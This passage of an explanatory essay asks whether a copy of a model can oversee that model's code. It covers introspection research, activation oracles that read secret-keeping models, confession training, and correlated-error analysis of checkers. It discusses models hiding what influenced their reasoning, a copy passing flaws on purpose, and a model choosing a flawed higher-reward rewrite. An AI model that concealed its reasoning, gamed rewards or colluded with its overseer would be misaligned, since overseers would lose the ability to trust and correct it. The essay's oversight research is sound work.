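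The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would abandon its answer if someone asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to what an overseer wants to know. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time. Both had trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, so a different model with enough examples may predict some of a model's faults as well as the model itself can.

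*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that if two models learned from different data, one may predict itself better because of those differences, without introspecting. Llama might, for instance, predict its own most likely answer whichever model it is asked about. This matters for a theory of introspection, but less for an engineer who only wants to predict M, since a copy's prediction would be just as accurate either way. It matters more if she wants to know why M gave its answer.

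The same researchers tested models on grammar and found, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that a model's stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they tracked other models'. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. It also found that this ability arises in ordinary training, whereas Binder and colleagues' models did poorly until they were trained on self-prediction. But performance did not transfer easily between tasks or models.

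These tests have limited practical value for a developer who already has M. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know what M would answer can just ask M. An overseer needs self-knowledge more for things it can't learn by running M again, such as why M chose a particular login check.

### Explaining its own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to this by asking about a model's internal workings. They trained an *explainer* model to answer questions about a *target* model, whose weights were fixed. An explainer that started from the target's weights was a fine-tuned copy of it, and other explainers started from different models.

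One task was to describe *features*, which are activation patterns that appear for a certain kind of input. If a pattern appears when the target reads "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers put the pattern directly into the explainer's input and trained the explainer on descriptions obtained with existing interpretability tools. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

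| Explainer | Held-out features: similarity to reference description (out of 100) | Full activations: how well the description predicts them (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a variant trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
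| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after training to align its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer: reuse the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The larger model did worse than the target, so its greater ability did not make up for having different weights. But models closely related to the target did about as well as the target, which suggests that an overseer needs activations similar to the target's rather than identical weights. Training the larger model to align its activations with the target's closed much of the gap. For this task, an earlier checkpoint or a fine-tuned copy might work as well as an exact copy.

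The target also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower. This could matter to a developer because reliable descriptions of a network's internals are expensive to obtain.

In another task, Li and colleagues gave a model the phrase "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, for example from France to Italy. When the target was Qwen3-8B, an explainer built from Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for one built from Llama-3.1-8B.

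The difference was larger in a task about hints. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The Qwen explainer was exactly right 83.4% of the time and the Llama explainer 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time and hardly ever said that removing the hint would change its answer. A copy may therefore contain the information needed to explain M but still explain M badly without training.

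For the hint task, an explainer could succeed by working out how Qwen would answer without the hint. As with self-prediction, a developer could get the same information directly, by rerunning Qwen without it. Feature descriptions are harder to get by rerunning the model, but the explainer learned them from interpretability tools and may have picked up the tools' errors. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

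### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is an overseer that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from the model whose activations it would read:

1. They run the target on some text and record its activations.
2. They add these activations to the oracle's own, at places in its input that they have reserved for them.
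3. They ask the oracle a question, such as what the target's goal is.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the target's instructions. In others, it used the activations to classify a text, or to predict the words before or after the part of the text that the activations came from. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

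The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. One group played Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but must never say it. From activations on prompts that didn't mention the word, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On another group of models, which followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

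The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before those models were fine-tuned to keep secrets. An overseer built from an earlier version of M can therefore extract some information from a later version's activations. This is encouraging for Hubinger's intermittent oversight, which also uses an earlier version of M to examine the current one. But 21% is far too low to rely on, and fine-tuning had changed the models in these tests in only a few narrow ways.

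Another test used models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people, including each person's favourite food. When asked directly, these models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly. Oracles that read the activations of the openly available models found the right answer about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Asking a model can reveal much more than this method does if the model is willing to answer, so the oracle is more useful when the model will not answer.

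Oracles can also appear to read more from a target's activations than they do. An oracle might reconstruct the target's input from its activations and then answer from that text alone, a problem known as *text inversion*. Its answers would then contain only what any reader of the transcript could work out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks in earlier work, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

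This objection applies less to the secret-word test, because the word wasn't in the text. The test also partly addresses the worry that a reporter only simulates human judgement, since a person who read the same text would not have known the word either. But the researchers could score the oracle only because they had chosen the secret themselves. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

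### Injected thoughts and privileged access

Researchers can also change a model's activations and test whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took the pattern of activations associated with a concept and added it to a model's activations while the model was answering. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", and included control trials in which he injected nothing. Models could sometimes detect an injected concept and name it. Claude Opus 4.1 identified "all caps", for instance.

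Claude reported the injection before it wrote anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. It also described the thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey cautions that the model may have made up such details because the prompt encouraged them.

Even perfect performance on this test would not show that a copy can report what M is thinking. The test measures whether an instance can detect a pattern that someone has injected into its activations. A fresh copy that reads M's transcript computes its activations without that pattern, so it has nothing to detect. The test provides only indirect evidence about copies, by showing whether a network of this kind can report on its own activations. If it can, a copy that reads M's whole transcript might be able to report on M's ordinary reasoning, because it computes that reasoning again as it reads.

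*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes other explanations that later work found for some of the successes. An injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which looks like detection when the question is whether it notices something. A model may also detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the concept. The paper also cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that models can solve some introspection tasks from clues in the input or by detecting a general abnormality.

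Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal form, in which a model correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model infers its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, by writing a sentence and judging from it whether the setting was high or low.

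In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this would make introspection too easy. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives the model more reliable information about its internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

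Researchers had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it was. When it asked for a factual sentence, they said it was low. In a second experiment, other models read the prompt and the sentence and guessed the temperature of the model that wrote it. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither did better than chance.

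Temperature is an unusual thing to ask about, however, because the software normally applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can only infer the setting from the words that the software picks. The result is good evidence against taking such self-reports at face value, but weaker evidence about knowledge that the network itself computes, such as whether a login check is sound.

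Song and colleagues' definition is close to what an engineer should require of a copy. The copy has no advantage if a rival company's model could work out the same thing from the transcript with the same amount of computing. But the definition also allows a modest kind of introspection, in which an outsider could learn what M knows, though only with much more computing. This could still be valuable to a developer who has to check thousands of changes a day.

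### Which representations a model can put into words

Christiano thought that the part of a network that does a task well might have little connection to the part that answers questions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related division in Claude. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), describes a set of representations in the middle layers, called the *J-space*, that the model can put into words.

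According to Anthropic's summary, Claude can use a representation in the J-space for many purposes. For example, once "France" is active there, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers found by intervening on the J-space that its patterns help cause Claude's performance on such tasks, although they are smaller than other patterns in the activations. When they prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

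Most of what Claude does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. If the same holds for overseeing code, a copy might report a plan that M reasoned through step by step, such as a plan to disable an alarm. It would be less likely to report a wrong rule that M applies without deliberate reasoning, such as when a login token expires. This is an extrapolation, since finding reportable representations does not show that Claude reports them accurately when asked about its own work.

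The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes reportable when many parts of the brain can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists associated with this theory, comment on the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey before the report was final, and it was revised partly in response to them. They scrutinized the findings as outsiders but did not independently replicate them.

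### Written reasoning and confessions

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can read this text without access to weights or activations, so an outsider can use it as well as a copy can. When the reasoning is complete and honest, the engineer has less need for an overseer with M's weights.

A model's written reasoning often omits information that influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a model's prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Li and colleagues' results for Qwen suggest that the missing information can still be available. Qwen rarely reported that a hint had affected its answer, but an explainer with Qwen's starting weights could usually do so after training. A monitor that reads only the written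 reasoning would miss this influence, whether it is a copy or an outsider.

OpenAI has tried training models to supply the missing information afterwards. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of a method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of the work. The model gives its normal answer and then a second output, the *confession*, which has its own reward.

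That reward depends only on honesty. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it earned by misbehaving. They hypothesise that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

In the login example, M would keep its score of 9 for the flawed rewrite even after confessing the flaw. This avoids the problem with Saunders's bonus for informative explanations, where M lost its high score by revealing the flaw. But the patch still earns only 8, so if an honest report adds the same reward after either action, the rewrite still scores higher. The engineer would learn about the flaw from the confession, but M would have no reason to avoid it.

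The method also needs someone to judge whether the confession is honest. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that when a model falsely reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the original work, so training may reward the false report whenever the judge misses the problem. The commenter accepts that the method can produce honest confessions of faults that people would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. A more capable model may be better at predicting this.

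The choice between a copy and an outsider also depends on whether another model could have found the violation by reading the same transcript. If it could, the confession may save work, but the engineer doesn't learn anything from it that only M knew.

### Information, reports and reliability

A model can contain information that it cannot report, and a correct report does not mean the model is reliable. Rubin and colleagues measured what a model contained separately from what it could report, using OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. The model read nine short numbered sentences. While it processed one of them, the researchers added a pattern to its activations without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when they added the pattern. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's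 activations just before the model answered.

| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Probe's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words and word fragments of training text | 98.3% | 11.1%, equal to chance |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a simple probe could extract the information from the model, but the model couldn't report it when asked. Later the model learned to report it, without any training designed for that purpose.

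The probe's success is weak evidence of knowledge, however. The probe reached 37.2% even before the model was trained, when the model's weights were random. An untrained network doesn't know which sentence has changed, but its architecture carries a trace of the change forward to where a trained probe can find it. Rubin and colleagues add that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers.

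The model's ability to report also depended on details of the test. When the researchers added the pattern a few layers later in the released model, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A model can therefore look much better or worse at reporting in one test than in a slightly different one.

A high score on one test doesn't establish that a model's reports are reliable. Rubin and colleagues cite research by Tang and colleagues showing that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something else that tends to accompany it. Such reports are accurate only as long as the two occur together. For example, M's copy might flag a login change as unsafe whenever the code looks unusual. It may do well on ordinary changes, where unusual code is often unsafe, but then approve a flawed change that looks routine.

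It also helps if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. After Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict itself, its predicted probabilities for the second character of its answers differed from the actual ones by an average of 8.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o and Llama predicted each other, training reduced the error only slightly, to 21.3 points. This is some of the better evidence that a model can estimate how likely it is to do something. But the researchers could calculate the error because they could run the model and see what it did.

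*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting neural networks, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Researchers found such access using questions whose answers they could check. To rely on a copy's account of the forty-file change, the engineer would need evidence that the copy's reports remain accurate on questions she cannot check.

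## Mistakes that a model and its copy share

A copy that accurately reported everything M believes could still approve a bad login change, because some of M's beliefs are false. If M has learned the wrong expiry time for login tokens, better introspection will not help, because the copy has learned the same wrong time. A copy that shared a bad aim with M might let the flaw through on purpose, but a shared honest mistake is enough for the copy to miss it.

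Two systems have *correlated errors* when they fail on the same cases more often than one would expect from their separate error rates. If M gets 10% of changes wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws, then 1% of changes will be wrong and still pass review only if the reviewer catches M's mistakes as often as it catches flaws in general.

### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some builders of critical systems used *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote on each output. They hoped that independent authors would make independent mistakes, so a majority would almost never be wrong at once. Engineers had long made a similar assumption about hardware, where components wear out separately.

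Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent authors are not enough. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs meet in use, the chance that one program fails is E[θ], and the chance that both fail is

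E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much the chance of failure differs from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure, and positive otherwise. Programs that rarely fail can therefore still have strongly correlated errors if their failures occur on the same few inputs.

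Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The difference arises because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

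When the overseer is a copy of the model M, θ(x) is the chance that an instance of M fails on case x. All instances given the same information have the same θ, because they have the same weights and differ only in the random sampling of their words. θ is close to 1 on cases where M has learned a wrong rule.

### An author and a checker with the same weights

Suppose that 90% of coding tasks are ordinary and M gets 5% of them wrong, while 10% are hard and M gets 80% of those wrong. A copy of M checks each result, and its chance of missing a flaw is the same as M's chance of making one. Each then fails on

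0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%

of cases. If their failures were independent, M would make a mistake and the copy would miss it in 0.125² = 1.6% of cases. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.6%,

about four times as high. The copy fails on only one case in eight, but it misses 53% of M's mistakes, because most of those mistakes are on hard cases.

The engineer could use five copies and reject a change if any of them objects. A flaw then gets through only if M makes it and all five copies miss it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.05⁶ + 0.1 × 0.8⁶ = 2.6% of cases. If the six mistakes were independent, this would happen in about four cases in a million.

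Now suppose she has a weaker model from another company, which misses 30% of flaws in both ordinary and hard cases. It leaves flaws in 0.125 × 0.3 = 3.75% of cases. On average, this checker misses flaws more than twice as often as the copy does, but it lets through fewer of M's flaws. The engineer would need four copies to do better than this one checker.

| Checker | Cases in which a flaw gets through |
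|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| One copy, if failures were independent | 1.6% |
| One copy | 6.6% |
| Five copies, any of which can reject | 2.6% |
| Weaker model that misses 30% of flaws everywhere | 3.75% |
| Weaker model that misses 20% on ordinary cases and 90% on hard ones | 8.1% |
| Model that cannot follow the work and approves everything | 12.5% |

Majority voting reduces errors less than a rule that lets any copy reject. If five copies each do the task and the majority decides, the result is wrong in 9.5% of cases. With a very large number of copies, this rises to 10%, because most copies are wrong on the hard cases and adding more makes a wrong majority more certain. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern, in which adding versions first helps and then hurts. They also worked through a more favourable case, with hypothetical programs that each failed about twice in 10,000 runs. It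 took 17 versions to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

### When a copy is the better checker

The example treats introducing a flaw and missing one as equally likely. Some flaws are easier to see than to avoid, and a copy will catch more of those than the calculation suggests. It may catch fewer flaws if M's work includes a persuasive explanation of why the code is right.

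Each copy also has an independent 20% chance of getting a hard case right, which is why five copies do so much better than one. But M's failures may be less random. Suppose M has learned wrong rules that make it always fail on four-fifths of the hard cases, and it never fails on the other hard cases. Its error rate is still 12.5%, but one copy now leaves 8.2% of cases with an undetected flaw. No number of copies can bring this below 8%, because extra copies help only with mistakes that M sometimes avoids.

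The example leaves out false alarms. Five copies will probably reject more good changes than one copy would. Missing fewer flaws doesn't by itself make a checker better, since a checker that rejected every change would miss none.

The most generous assumption is that the weaker model's misses have nothing to do with M's. For two systems with different chances of failure, θ and φ, the chance that both fail is

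E[θφ] = E[θ] × E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ).

The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. A weaker model that misses 20% of flaws in ordinary cases and 90% in hard ones misses 27% on average, which is slightly better than 30%. But it leaves an undetected flaw in 8.1% of cases, more than the copy does, because it does worst on the cases where M is most likely to make mistakes. Different weights don't help if the checker fails on the same cases as M.

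A fully independent checker is worse than the copy if it misses more than 53% of M's mistakes, which is the share the copy misses. If the outside checker cannot follow a forty-file change at all, it can only approve everything, reject everything or guess, and the copy is a much better checker. Proposals for overseeing superhuman systems are concerned with this situation. For work that several models can follow, the choice depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

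### Programs by different people

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested on human programmers the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

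Six of the programs never failed, and every one was right on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults that the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers.

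In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so these faults were not peculiar to one university's teaching. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error.

They also suggested that testing removes faults peculiar to one program more easily than the subtle faults that programs share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this possibility as a trade-off, since debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A developer who tests M and a rival model on the same benchmarks and fixes whatever fails could similarly make the two models less diverse.

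Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small application and that their result didn't make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment matters for oversight mainly because the programmers didn't have the shared weights of a model and its copy, and had agreed not to discuss their work. Their errors were still correlated because they were solving the same problem.

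### Whether models from different companies err alike

Models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike models' mistakes are. For every pair of models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, it took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer.

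| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This statistic differs from the one in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which measures how often two systems fail together, whether or not they fail in the same way. Both statistics matter to an engineer who has two models do the same calculation. If both models get it wrong, she can tell that something is wrong when their answers differ, but she gets no warning when their answers match.

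Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of the agreement is associated with sharing a company or an architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, their regression predicts that two unrelated models of average accuracy agree about 40% of the time. Coming from the same company adds 6.6 percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture adds 7.6. Two models that share both would therefore agree about 41 points more often than chance, and replacing one with an unrelated model would remove roughly 14 of those points, or a third. On HELM, coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points to an agreement rate that is already 27 points above chance.

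These comparisons are between different models, such as a large and a small one from the same company. An exact copy of M should agree with M more often than another model from the same company does, so replacing a copy with a different company's model probably removes more of the correlation than these figures suggest. But it removes only part of the correlation, since even unrelated models agreed far more often than they would by chance.

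Models from different suppliers can also make the same mistakes. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often when both are wrong, six times the effect of coming from the same company. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both correctly answer a wrongly marked question will be counted as sharing an error. The regression cannot separate this from a real tendency of accurate models to make the same mistakes.

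### Chance-adjusted similarity, and judges that favour it

Comparing the errors of accurate models is difficult because accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this, called *CAPA* (for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement"). For multiple-choice questions it is

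κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has n options, then

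c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1. Two models that give different wrong answers to a question count as disagreeing, whereas some earlier measures ignored such differences.

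Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For instance, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

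More accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble a good judge more closely, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. Similarity and score were still correlated for every judge, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. A developer who replaces a copy of M with another company's model to avoid a judge that favours its own work can therefore still end up with a judge that is too lenient.

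Kim and colleagues marked models' answers using the answers of another model, the judge, as the key. When the judge and the model being marked made the same mistake, it counted as correct. The method therefore overrated models weaker than the judge, most of all those from the judge's own company. It underrated stronger models, which lost credit when they were right and the judge was wrong.

Similarity also affects what a model can learn from an overseer. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model learns from a weaker teacher's labels and may outperform it. Goel and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of small models and 15 language tasks. Training raised the stronger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The stronger models gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had initially made different mistakes.

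Part of the student's gain came from knowledge that the teacher had and the student lacked. The teacher correctly answered some questions that the student got wrong even after a separate training run on correct answers. When trained by the teacher instead, the student got 42.2% of these questions right. It would have had much less new knowledge to gain from labels supplied by a copy of itself.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the researchers had no firm explanation. The models all date from before February 2025, and the tests were all multiple-choice,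 so it is uncertain how far the result applies to today's models when they write code.

### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of checker. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. The paper measured a checker's benefit by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of its accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is the expected improvement from discarding rejected solutions and trying again until one passes.

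Verification gave the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions and the largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families. As models got better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Even when the 'verifier' and solver came from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions resembled the solver's.

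Part of this difference may come from the solvers rather than the verifiers. A strong model that checks its own answers has few mistakes to find, and those are probably subtle. Many of the models it checks from other families are weaker and make more obvious mistakes. Because these solvers differ in both competence and how closely they are related to the verifier, the comparison cannot show how much a strong model would gain from being checked by an equally strong model from another family.

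Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests why stronger models might gain less from checking themselves. In the worked example, suppose M's failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5% on ordinary cases but stays the same on hard ones. Its overall error rate falls from 12.5% to 8.5%. Almost all the remaining mistakes are now on hard cases, so a copy misses 76% of M's mistakes, up from 53%. M is now less useful as a checker of its own work, although slightly fewer flaws get through overall.

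Another explanation, proposed by Lu and colleagues, is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a second check by the same model to find. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Xiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own programs. It may have done most of its checking during the first attempt, which took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

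The gains also depended on the kind of task, and were larger for Sudoku and school mathematics than for questions of fact. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid row by row even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle, but it needs to know a fact to check it. Code contains both kinds of problem. A copy could find by careful reading that a loop runs one time too many, but reading will not correct its false belief about when the company's tokens expire.

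### Competence and independence in code review

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 improved its own programs on review and made Claude's worse. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 89.7% of the programs passed, compared with 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed itself. Claude repaired 26 of the 33 failing drafts and broke 5 working ones. The outside reviewer therefore did better than the copy on GPT-5.5's drafts and worse on Claude's, and the stronger model was the better reviewer in both cases. Claude scored 91.4% when it wrote the programs alone, so these results give no sign that independence helped beyond Claude's greater skill.

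*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined whether reviewers find different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. New sessions of Claude then looked for the errors, as did three models from other companies. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight outside model, did no better than Claude.

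Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both Claude and GPT-5.4. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been about 54, given how many each model found alone. Their misses were therefore correlated, even though different companies made the models. Sessions of the same model overlapped more in the errors they found. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

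Claude did somewhat better than the outsiders on code and clearly worse on tutorials. Song suggests that a copy may understand the structure of its own code better, but the difference on code was small and he did not test it for significance. He also lists other weaknesses in the study, such as incomplete records for the Claude reviews and an automatic scoring method that no one checked by hand.

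A more basic limitation is that Claude inserted the errors deliberately. It knew they were errors, so a copy has a fair chance of recognising them. The mistakes that matter most in oversight are the ones M makes because it believes it is right, so testing with planted errors probably makes a copy look like a better overseer than it is.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested reviewers on mistakes that models had made themselves. Ten current models, including four Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed one another's code and their own. Each of 1,090 wrong implementations was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, and the reviewer judged the two separately. The more lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer accepted the correct version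 and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

Switching reviewers in that experiment mostly traded missed flaws for false alarms, or the reverse. A strict model from another supplier could look far more independent than a lenient copy just because it rejects more of everything. The reviewers may also have lacked information they needed, in which case switching suppliers would not have helped. For example, if tokens must expire after an hour but this isn't stated in the code or the request, every model has to guess, and models with similar training may make the same guess.

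An engineer choosing a checker therefore needs to know how often it misses M's mistakes and how often it rejects M's sound work. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the errors of each pair of model and judge against known answers. For the login software, she could collect changes by M that later turned out to be flawed, mix them with sound ones, and test both a copy and an outsider on them. In the worked example, the copy would miss 53% of the flaws and the independent outsider 30%, although their average error rates suggest that the copy is the better checker. But her collection would contain only mistakes that someone had caught. If reviewers and tests tend to catch the mistakes that are peculiar to M, as Knight and Leveson suspected of their programs, the collection will lack the mistakes that every available checker shares.

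## Leniency of models toward their own work

An overseer built from M can let a bad login change through even when it knows enough to find the flaw. It may favour the code because it would have written it the same way, or judge it leniently because the conversation presents it as the overseer's own work. The engineer needs to distinguish these effects from mistakes the overseer shares with M, because the remedies differ.

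- A *shared blind spot* raises the rating of any work that contains the mistake, whoever wrote it.
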